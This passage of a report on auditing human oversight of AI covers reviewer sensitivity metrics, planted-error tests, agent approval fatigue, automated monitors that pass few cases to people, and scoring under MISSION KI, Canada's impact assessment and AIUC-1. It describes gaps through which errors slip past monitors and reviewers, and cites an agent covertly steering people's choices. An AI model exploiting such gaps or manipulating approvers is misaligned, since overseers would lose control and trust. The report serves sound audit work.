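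In a simple model of review, each output gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look suspicious. The reviewer changes an output when the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from wrong and correct outputs, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance between the reviewer's threshold and the midpoint between those averages.

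The auditor can calculate both from the correction rate (H, for "hits") and the wrongful override rate (F, for "false alarms"):

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of 50% gives 0, smaller shares give negative numbers and larger shares give positive ones. For the invented employer, H is 0.52 and F is 0.02:

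- z(0.52) = 0.05 and z(0.02) = −2.05
- d′ = 0.05 − (−2.05) = about 2.1
- c = −[0.05 + (−2.05)] / 2 = about 1.0

A d′ of 0 would mean that reviewers change correct outputs as often as wrong ones. The employer's reviewers have a d′ of 2.1, so they can tell the two apart fairly well. Their positive c means that they lean towards accepting the tool's outputs.

This leaning isn't necessarily a fault, because when most outputs are correct, it makes sense to demand good evidence before changing one. Reviewers with the same sensitivity but no bias in either direction would correct about 85% of wrong results and wrongly change about 15% of correct ones. If the tool were wrong for 500 of the 10,000 applications, they would fix about 430 errors but create about 1,390 new ones.

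An employer can also use the two numbers to choose a remedy. If sensitivity is low, the reviewers probably need more time, better information or more training. If they can recognise errors but are reluctant to overrule the tool, the employer should look at whether overrides mean extra work or trouble with a manager. At the invented employer, telling reviewers to override more often would correct more errors but also overturn more correct results. Giving them more than 36 seconds per application might let them do better on both.

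Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used the same formulas in an experiment that shows why measuring accuracy alone isn't enough. They asked 290 people to judge whether a particular theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge didn't affect how much evidence they needed. The participants were lay people solving puzzles, and a hit meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI error. In hiring, though, a new screen could similarly leave reviewers' accuracy unchanged while increasing wrong rejections and reducing wrong interviews, or the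 reverse.

The formulas for d′ and c assume that reviewers' impressions of wrong and correct outputs follow normal curves of equal width. An auditor can't check this from one pair of rates, but could if reviewers also rated how sure they were about each decision. The formulas also fail if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly. It's best to calculate d′ and c for each reviewer separately, because combining the results of a cautious reviewer and a bold one can misleadingly suggest that both are average. I would still put the three simple rates first in an audit report, since most readers can understand them without knowing statistics.

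### Comparing the test with the employer's logs

The test results make it easier to interpret the 450 overrides in the employer's logs. Suppose the tool is wrong for 5% of the 10,000 applications, so that 500 results are wrong and 9,500 are correct. At the rates in the test, the reviewers would produce:

- 52% of 500 = 260 corrections
- 2% of 9,500 = 190 wrongful overrides
- 260 + 190 = 450 overrides in total

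The reviewers would miss 240 of the 500 errors, almost half, and 190 of their 450 overrides would be mistakes. But the logs show an override rate of 4.5%, which is close to the tool's error rate of 5%, so a manager could easily conclude that the reviewers catch nearly everything.

The auditor can also estimate how often the tool is wrong by dividing the override rate minus F by H minus F, which gives (0.045 − 0.02) ÷ (0.52 − 0.02) = 5%. This estimate is rough. Varying the wrongful override rate across its interval of 1.3% to 3.1% gives a tool error rate between about 3% and 6%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the correction rate. Directly checking a random sample of the tool's results would provide better evidence.

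The auditor can now change the checklist item on whether reviewers exercise independent judgement from "no evidence" to "partial". The reviewers do correct wrong results, but the auditor still has to read the reasons they recorded.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

The experts in the EduPanel study also expressed doubts without changing their scores much. They first scored 12 videos on 10 criteria without help. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that its scores had been altered.

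The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.1, roughly half that of the invented employer's reviewers. But the experts revised their own scores only slightly more often after a planted error (21% of the time) than after a correct AI score (17%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise problematic outputs without necessarily changing their ratings.

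That doesn't mean the experts failed to correct the AI, because they had already given their own scores and an expert whose score was right only had to leave it alone. At the invented employer, by contrast, the tool's proposal takes effect once a reviewer confirms it, so a reviewer's doubt doesn't help the applicant unless it leads to a change. Hesitation can be harmless or harmful depending on whose answer stands by default. An auditor should therefore trace the effect on the final outcome and not just count revisions.

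### How many errors to plant

Small tests can make reviewers look better than they are. If a reviewer catches 30 of 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, because a reviewer who misses one error in ten has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the reviewer would need to catch about 60 out of 60.

When reviewers miss more errors, the auditor needs to plant more to get a precise result. With 100 planted errors, the invented employer's correction rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take nearly 400 errors. If each of the two reviewers handled 50 of the 100 errors, the margin for each would be about 14 points, so the auditor couldn't confidently say which reviewer was better unless their results were far apart.

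The number of correct test cases matters too. If the auditor had used only 50 correct results, a wrongful override rate of 2% would have meant a single mistake, and chance could easily have doubled the rate or reduced it to zero.

A small company that can't run a test this large could plant a few errors every month and combine the results over a year or two, as long as the tool, the reviewers and the workload stay much the same. Otherwise the result would be an average over different arrangements. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. A major change in either is a sensible reason to test again, because the old result came from a different tool or team.

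### Why reviewers may do better in a test

Errors are usually more common in a test than in real work, which makes them easier to catch. At the invented employer, 10% of the test cases are wrong, twice the assumed rate in real work. Mixing the test cases with half a year of real applications mostly solves this. Among 5,000 real applications and 1,000 test cases, the reviewers would see about 350 wrong results, or 5.8%, compared with 10% if they worked through the test cases alone over two days. Mixing helps less with a very accurate tool, because the planted errors may outnumber the real ones.

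Reviewers may also recognise the test. Pistillo and colleagues think tests like these plausibly overstate detection in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The auditor can check the logs for signs of this by comparing the time reviewers spent on correct test cases with the time they spent on similar real cases. Planted errors are less useful here, since a reviewer who finds an error will take longer anyway.

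Feedback also changes the result. In the programming study, participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had turned out. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A company has good reason to repeat such tests as training. But reviewers are most alert just after feedback, so the auditor should test them again some months later, with new cases, to see whether the improvement lasted.

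Even a modest difference between the test and real work would matter. If the invented employer's reviewers corrected only 40% of errors in everyday work and their wrongful override rate stayed at 2%, the same 450 overrides would imply that the tool made about 660 errors and that the reviewers missed almost 400 of them. The auditor should treat the 52% as an estimate of how reviewers perform under fairly good conditions.

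### Work without a known right answer

An employer never finds out how most rejected applicants would have done in the job. It can track how the people it hired perform, but they may differ from those it turned away. A planted-error test in hiring therefore works best for factual mistakes, such as a tool overlooking a licence listed in the application. It can't show which of two suitable candidates would have been better.

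Fairness raises a further problem because people disagree about what it requires. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that anyone measuring how well reviewers detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness. One employer might compare the shares of men and women it invites, while another might compare how often it rejects suitable men and suitable women. The same results can pass one standard and fail the other. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether a deployer's reviewers would have to follow the provider's standard, for instance if the provider of a hiring tool set minimum selection rates for minority groups. They argue that an unstable standard makes it hard to determine whether automation bias has unduly influenced a reviewer, and that expert testimony seems to be the only viable way to prove it for now. Their conclusion fits disputes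 about fairness, but it seems too pessimistic for clear factual errors, where a planted-error test can show directly how often reviewers follow wrong advice.

An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can still test whether reviewers are consistent. For example, the auditor could give reviewers two versions of the same application, weeks apart, that differ only in the applicant's name. If they regularly reach different decisions, the review has a problem, whichever decision is right. Passing this test doesn't show that the review is good, because reviewers could make the same mistake both times.

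As a further precaution, auditors can score the test under several definitions of the right answer. The EduPanel study used five: one researcher's judgement and four ways of combining the experts' blind scores, such as the average and the median. Under each definition, a planted error received lower agreement than a correct score 77% or 78% of the time. This consistency makes the finding more convincing, because the experts' scores agreed only moderately with one another. If a company's results change greatly with the definition, the auditor should report the range.

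### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers have another way to measure review, which looks at whether people rely on the AI when they should. Gaube and colleagues call this appropriate reliance. To measure it, a researcher asks people for their own answer first, shows them the AI's answer, and then asks for a final decision. Two rates are especially useful:

- Of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
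- Of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a loan officer assesses 200 applications this way. In 40 cases, the officer is wrong at first and the AI is right, and the officer accepts the AI's answer in 30 of them (75%). In another 20, the officer is right at first and the AI is wrong. The officer keeps the right answer in only 12 of these (60%) and abandons it because of the AI in the other 8.

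If a reviewer confirms a wrong result, the auditor can't tell from the correction rate whether the reviewer didn't know the right answer or knew it but deferred to the tool. In the first case the reviewer may need training, while in the second the bank should look at how strongly it encourages staff to follow the AI.

Reliance measures still need a known right answer, and they leave out cases where the person and the AI were both wrong at first. These may be the most dangerous errors, because nobody in the process has noticed them, so an auditor should report them separately.

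Asking reviewers for their own answer first also changes the work. They have to read the case before they see the AI's proposal, which takes longer and may make them more independent than usual. However, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring an independent assessment did not make oversight more effective. If the company's reviewers normally see the AI's answer straight away, the auditor should measure their performance with a planted-error test and use the reliance measures only to find out why they miss errors.

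## Assessing oversight of AI agents that take many actions

The invented employer's tool makes one proposal per application, so the two reviewers can at least open each one. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps with software tools, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. Suppose the employer replaced its tool with an agent that took 20 actions for each of the 10,000 applications, from reading the CV to booking the interview. The reviewers would then have 100 hours to check 200,000 actions, or 1.8 seconds for each.

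Hiring more reviewers would help only for a while, because a company can add agents much faster than staff. Pistillo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on one mathematical problem. Reading everything they produced would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years. Review also slows agents down. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic reports that its agent spends around 80% of session time waiting for a person, which gives companies a strong reason to drop the approval step.

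### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that many users choose to stop approving each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks for this approval by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

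Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. This would be a change from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't mean the user caught an error. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic didn't measure how many errors users missed, so an assessor should treat an interruption rate as cautiously as an override rate.

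Anthropic also analysed nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a software tool) by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement. This is an upper estimate, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

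Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's data appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the employer's agent would take 1,600 irreversible actions a year, and the reviewers could spend almost four minutes on each. But nearly half of the data came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. A hiring agent that wrote to every applicant would take at least 10,000 irreversible actions, and the reviewers would again have only 36 seconds for each. An assessor therefore has to count the irreversible actions at the company in question.

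Asking for approval too often causes approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests and just accept them. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of permission requests. A high approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't by itself prove that people have stopped checking. Auditors could plant harmful requests to find out whether users are still reading.

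Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and its study didn't compare harm with and without approvals. The argument still has some support, because nobody can review an action properly in 1.8 seconds.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

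Software companies' detailed records of who reviewed what are some of the best evidence on what happens when output grows faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague traditionally checks before they take effect) per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

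| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and to have clicked "approve" on most of the rest, although some may have read a change carefully and had nothing to say. An assessor who counted reviews per person would have concluded that oversight had doubled.

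The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. Perhaps the missing human reviews would have caught few serious errors, or the automated reviews replaced them well. Counting reversals also misses some damage, such as security flaws nobody has found yet, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to quality. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so others may not see the same increase in output. AI also may not have caused all of that increase. The researchers' main estimate, based on comparing developers in the same months, is that AI itself raised output by about 46%.

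Public projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the paper weighted results by contributor. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Even in early 2024, before such tools were in use, only about 50% of these people's pull requests had a review, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

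Some oversight also goes unrecorded. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but notes that maintainers may have read them without leaving a comment. A company that wants credit for its reviews should record them even when reviewers leave no comment.

### What to examine instead of every action

An assessor should first list everything the agent can do and find out which actions need a person's approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's task. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility.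 The agent takes some by itself, notifies a person about others and waits for approval of the rest. A company can also forbid some actions entirely. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes a scheme in which the agent can't change permissions, because the harm could be severe and hard to undo.

One approval can cover many actions. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later version of a permitted command looks suspicious. These settings reduce approval fatigue, but a log could list every action as approved when a person had clicked only once, months earlier. The assessor should count how many actions each click covered.

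The information shown to the approver matters just as much. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, for example that a command will back up a database without changing it. This helps only if the explanation is correct. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. To know how much the agent influenced them, we'd need to know how often people chose that option without its advice. The risk still justifies having an assessor compare a sample of explanations with what the actions did, and check that approvers can open the original documents.

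Whether people can undo an action often depends on how soon they notice the mistake. An employer can withdraw a mistaken rejection on the same day, but not easily after someone else has taken the job. The assessor should ask how long each type of action remains reversible and have the company reverse one in a test copy of the system. If the company checks the agent's work weekly but can undo its payments for only a day, the ability to undo them offers little protection.

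The assessor should also watch someone stop the agent and measure the time from the decision to stop until the last action. A stop button may halt the main agent but not the other agents it started, or queued emails may still go out. The person on duty at night needs to be able to use the button without waiting for an engineer.

Finally, someone other than the approver should review a sample of completed work, including random and suspicious cases. It's best to review tasks from start to finish. An agent might look up an applicant's age, change a search filter and then draw up a shortlist, and none of these steps would look discriminatory by itself.

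### Singapore's framework and the AIUC-1 standard

Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance, while AIUC-1 is a private standard that companies can have their agents certified against. arc42's *AIUC-1*, a page on a software quality site, notes that a single small company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is behind the standard. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, covering privacy, security, safety and other risks.

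IMDA recommends training the people who oversee agents to recognise an agent's typical failures, making sure they know the subject, and regularly auditing their work. The audits can track override rates and response times, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. IMDA treats a low override rate or a short response time as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but sets no minimum for either. It also recommends preventing the agent from acting when the approval system fails or no reviewer is available.

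In one of IMDA's case studies, X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps human approval at stages such as shortlisting and final selection, and trains recruiters to expect errors with unusual career paths. The case study doesn't report how often recruiters catch such errors. An assessor should also ask whether the recruiters look at the people the agent left off the shortlist.

AIUC-1's control C007 covers high-risk outputs. According to myctrl.tools, a site that reproduces the text, the criteria for identifying such outputs are "core" evidence, while the workflow for human review is "supplemental", something a company "may include". Under that wording, a company could document what counts as high-risk without showing who reviews it, so an assessor should ask for the workflow as well. *Safety*, an unofficial summary on aiuc1.pages.dev, also lists controls that let users pause, stop or redirect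 an agent.

The standard also has a control on unsafe tool calls. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Reliability Controls*, a vendor's set of rules for meeting it, blocks consequential actions that lack human approval. Other certified companies may apply the control differently. An assessor who receives an AIUC-1 certificate should check which agents it covers, since the Cloud Security Alliance says companies with several agents typically start with the highest-risk ones.

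Singapore's framework gives better guidance on checking reviewers' work, but an AIUC-1 certificate shows that someone has assessed the company. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends that skilled and functionally independent people review AI used by financial institutions.

### When an automated monitor chooses the cases

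Companies increasingly use software to check what agents do and pass only some cases to people. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 session records a week and that people review about 50 of them. They estimate that these 50 represent about 0.0001% of the agents' activity or less. The quality of the oversight therefore depends almost entirely on the monitor and the filters that choose the 50. The percentage alone doesn't measure that quality, because 50 well-chosen cases could include the most serious ones.

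This arrangement is human-in-the-loop for actions that a person must approve before they take effect. For the rest, it is human-on-the-loop if someone follows the monitor's results, can stop the agent and can change what the monitor looks for. If nobody does, the monitor is an automated control. It may work well, but the company shouldn't get credit for it as human oversight.

Decisions about individuals need a stricter standard. Under the ICO's draft guidance, decisions about applicants whom the monitor cleared would lack meaningful human involvement, for the same reason that spot checks aren't enough. The ICO (2026) planned dedicated guidance on agentic AI for 2026/27.

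Cases for human review should be chosen independently of the agent. Shankar S, in another submission to the Financial Stability Board, criticises arrangements in which people step in when the AI reports low confidence. If the AI is confident and wrong, nobody sees the case. A separate monitor reduces this problem but may miss the same errors as the agent, especially if both use the same underlying model. Reviewers may also filter cases themselves. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 13% used AI to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. An assessor should therefore ask reviewers how they choose what to read.

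An automated monitor can still be better than an exhausted person. The software developer Simon Willison thinks this is true of automatic approval in Claude Code, but notes that it lets some harmful actions through.

To see why the assessor has to test the monitor and the reviewers together, suppose that 1,000 of the 200,000 actions by the employer's hypothetical agent are wrong. The monitor flags 2,000 actions, including 600 of the wrong ones, and the reviewers have three minutes for each. If they detect 65% of the errors they see, as they did in the planted-error test:

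- The reviewers detect 65% of 600 = 390 wrong actions.
- They let the other 210 through.
- The monitor never shows them the remaining 400.

Of the 1,000 wrong actions, 610 (61%) would get past both the monitor and the reviewers, even though the employer could truthfully say that it monitors every action and that its reviewers detect 65% of the errors they see. Better reviewers couldn't reduce that share below 40%, because they never see 400 of those actions. A more sensitive monitor would send them more cases but leave them less time for each one.

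A random sample of the unflagged actions would reveal such gaps only slowly. The 400 missed errors are among 198,000 unflagged actions, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two. Planted errors reveal gaps faster, but they cover only the kinds of error the tester thought of, so the company needs both. The assessor should also switch off the monitor in a test copy to see whether the agent stops or carries on unwatched.

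### Measuring what gets through and how long repair takes

Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose two measures that cover the whole chain. They want governments to collect both from developers of the most advanced AI, which now use agents for much of their own research. Both would also be useful at an ordinary company.

The first is end-to-end detection, in which testers plant flaws throughout the agents' activity and count the share that gets past both the monitors and the people, which is the 61% in the employer's example. Ordinary planted-error tests give errors directly to a reviewer, so they can't show that the monitor sends reviewers the wrong cases or that some of the agent's actions go unmonitored. If a company's agent paid invoices, for example, an end-to-end test might show that staff spot false invoices well but never see those below a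 certain amount. The testers would need to block the planted payments before any money left the account.

Apollo has planted failures in real agent records to test automated monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the people who review the flagged cases, and Pistillo and colleagues know of none. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Apollo runs tests of this kind and might benefit if governments required them, but that doesn't weaken the case for measuring whether reviewers catch what monitors miss.

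The other measure, time-to-review-and-patch, adds up three delays: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to an adequate repair. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. At ten actions a minute, an agent could take nearly 1,700 actions over the full delay.

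The three delays would show where oversight is slow at an ordinary company. Alerts might go to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends, or the reviewer might have to find an engineer to switch off the agent. The measurement should continue until the company has repaired the harm, because stopping a hiring agent doesn't correct the rejections it has already sent. Companies should report the longest delays as well as the average, since a sudden rush of alerts can overwhelm a small team. Pistillo and colleagues give an example in which 5,000 flags reach reviewers who handle about 50 a week. Clearing them at that rate would take 100 weeks.

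Published figures on timing are incomplete. Anthropic says that people almost always review a session within a week, or within a few days soon after a new model's release, but this doesn't include the time to repair any harm. A company without real incidents could run a drill by planting a harmless fault in a test copy on a Sunday evening and timing the response. Because a company could make its response times look better by closing alerts without investigating them, an assessor should read those times together with the share of planted flaws that got through.

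## How existing assessment schemes score human oversight

In the planted-error test, the invented employer's reviewers corrected 52% of the tool's wrong results and wrongly changed 2% of the correct ones. Most schemes for assessing AI have no obvious place for such figures. They rely mainly on documents that describe the oversight, and they differ widely in how they convert this evidence into points, grades or a pass.

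The schemes compared here assess either a single AI application or how an organisation manages its AI, unlike indices that rank whole companies. None of these schemes publishes a simple percentage weight for human oversight, so an assessor has to work out how much it counts by tracing how an answer about it affects the result.

### Germany's MISSION KI standard

MISSION KI is a voluntary German quality standard for AI systems that fall below the AI Act's high-risk threshold ("KI" is the German abbreviation for AI). It came out of a government-funded project of the same name, led by acatech, Germany's academy of engineering. According to acatech's *MISSION KI*, the project ran from May 2023 to December 2025 and had €32.5 million, which also covered work on data sharing and support for start-ups. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) lists the organisations that developed the standard, including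 PwC Germany, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and VDE itself, a technology association that also tests and certifies products.

The invented employer couldn't use this standard for its scoring tool, because recruitment tools generally count as high-risk. A better example is the complaints desk described earlier, where an AI system drafts replies and an employee must read each one and press "send".

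"Human oversight" is too vague to grade directly, so the standard uses a method called VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables). The assessor breaks a value down into criteria, finds indicators for each criterion, and ends with observables, which are facts that someone can check. One of the standard's sources is an earlier specification, VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022). The *MISSION KI* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists six values. One is human oversight and control, and its two criteria are people's capacity to act and human supervision.

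The assessor grades each observable from A, the strongest, to D, which means that the company doesn't meet the requirement. The grades depend on whether the company has done the required analyses, put measures in place and, where relevant, explicitly accepted the remaining risk. For the complaints desk, the breakdown might look like this. The value and the criterion come from the standard, while the indicator and the grades are invented to show the method:

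- Value: human oversight and control
- Criterion: human supervision
- Indicator: whether employees can stop a wrong reply before the customer receives it
- Observable: how the company has prepared them to do so
  - A: it has analysed which errors employees are likely to miss, taken measures against them and accepted the remaining risk
  - B: it has done the analysis and taken measures, but nobody has accepted the remaining risk
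  - C: it has a review step but no analysis
  - D: it has no working review step

Whether a B is good enough for the desk depends on an earlier step, the analysis of protection needs. In that step, the company considers what harm a system failure could cause and classes the need for protection as high, moderate or low. It might class the need as moderate for a desk that handles complaints about late parcels, where a bad reply is a nuisance. The need is high for a gas supplier's desk, because a bad reply to a customer who smells gas could be dangerous.

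A high need requires an A, so the gas supplier fails with its B. The OECD's description doesn't give the minimum for the other two classes, but if a moderate need requires a B, the parcel company passes with the same evidence.

The assessor compares each criterion with its own minimum. Human supervision is therefore a gate, meaning that a company must meet the minimum for it even if its cybersecurity is excellent. Within a criterion, a high grade may still offset a low one, because the assessor combines the grades for its observables into one. For example, an A for the desk's stop button and a C for the time employees have to read would combine into a B if the assessor averaged them, or a C if the lower grade counted. The OECD doesn't explain which rule applies, so anyone who relies on a MISSION KI report should read the grades for the individual observables.

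A company can also exclude any value except reliability, wholly or in part, under conditions defined in the protection needs analysis. The OECD gives the example of an AI that distributes electricity, for which non-discrimination matters less than transparency. This is sensible, since an assessor shouldn't waste time on harms that can't occur. But it means whoever analyses the protection needs largely decides how much weight human oversight gets.

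The company itself usually determines the protection needs, since the standard is designed for self-assessment and outside validation is optional. A company that wants help can hire VDE, which offers in *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) to prepare the protection needs analysis and document the results with the customer. VDE knows the standard well and may improve the assessment, but a consultant who writes the analysis with the customer isn't an independent auditor. Readers should therefore check the protection needs before looking at the grades.

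The OECD describes the overall result as a pass or fail "plausibility check". A pass means the documented measures appear appropriate for the needs, but it does not quantify the remaining risk. The process encourages technical tests, but the OECD mentions none that measure how many errors reviewers catch. The complaints desk could probably pass without knowing how many wrong drafts its employees send.

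The result applies only to the version of the system that the company assessed. It lapses if the purpose changes, if outside conditions change materially or if the company significantly modifies the system. None of these triggers clearly covers a change of reviewers. If the complaints desk replaced its experienced employees with temporary staff, its oversight could get much worse while the report remained valid.

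### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using an automated decision system. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees how the federal government manages itself, runs the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* explains that the questionnaire is open source, so companies may use it too.

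The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, even when the officer makes the final decision. Departments therefore can't avoid the assessment by putting a person at the end of the process. This removes the incentive, which European data protection law creates, to overstate human involvement.

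The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, sets out how the scoring works. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures that reduce the risk. More risk points mean a riskier system:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
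| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Human oversight has no area of its own. A process for overriding the system falls under procedural fairness, along with audit trails, the system's explanations and ways for people to challenge a decision. Procedural fairness, data quality and privacy share 67 points.

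The assessment has no published weight for human oversight, although each question has fixed points. The Secretariat's description gives the maximum score for each area but not the points for each question. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Secretariat sets these points by judging how significant each question is relative to the others. Since the code is open, an assessor could look up the points and add up those related to oversight, but would first have to decide which questions count. It may be unclear, for example, whether to count a question about audit trails, since an audit trail helps reviewers only if someone reads it.

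The credit for mitigation is all or nothing. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 62 points, can deduct 15% from its risk score. With 61 points, it can deduct nothing, the same as if it had no mitigation at all. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in processing claims, based on an older version of the questionnaire, show a risk score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a final score that was still 30.

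The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. On risk questions, though, a department that doesn't know how its system could harm people gets a lower risk score than one that has found out.

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four impact levels. Level I, for systems with little or no impact, covers scores up to 25%. Level II goes up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV, for systems with very high impact, covers all higher scores.

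The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then requires the department to apply the measures that Appendix C lists for that level. From Level II upwards, the department must have experts review the system, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. In the 2023 version of Appendix C, systems at Levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a person had to make the final decision. The government revises the directive periodically, so an assessor should check the current appendix.

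### How one answer can change the Canadian result

The invented employer could fill in the questionnaire as an exercise, although it isn't a government department. Suppose its hiring tool has 90 risk points and 60 mitigation points when the employer reaches a question about whether staff can override the tool, and that "yes" is worth two points.

| | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation points | 62 of 77 (80.5%) | 60 of 77 (77.9%) |
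| Deduction from the risk score | 15% | None |
| Final score | 76.5 of 169 (45%) | 90 of 169 (53%) |
| Impact level | II | III |
| Who makes the final decision (2023 rules) | The system may decide | A person must decide |

The employer gets two points for confirming that people can override the tool, and the resulting deduction lowers the tool from Level III to Level II, where no person has to make the decision. Two points for better privacy measures would have had the same effect. This can happen to any system with a risk score between 87 and 99.

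For most systems, the same answer would change nothing. If the employer had only 50 other mitigation points, two more would leave it below the threshold, and if it had 70, it would get the deduction without them. The effective weight of a question about overrides therefore depends on all the other mitigation answers, so an assessor can't calculate it from the question's points alone.

Within the mitigation score, high marks on other measures can fully offset weak oversight. A department that earned no points for overrides could still reach 62 points with good consultations, data quality and privacy. At Levels III and IV, a person has to make the final decision, however good the other measures are. But the rule specifies only who decides, so a person who spends 36 seconds on each case could still satisfy it on paper.

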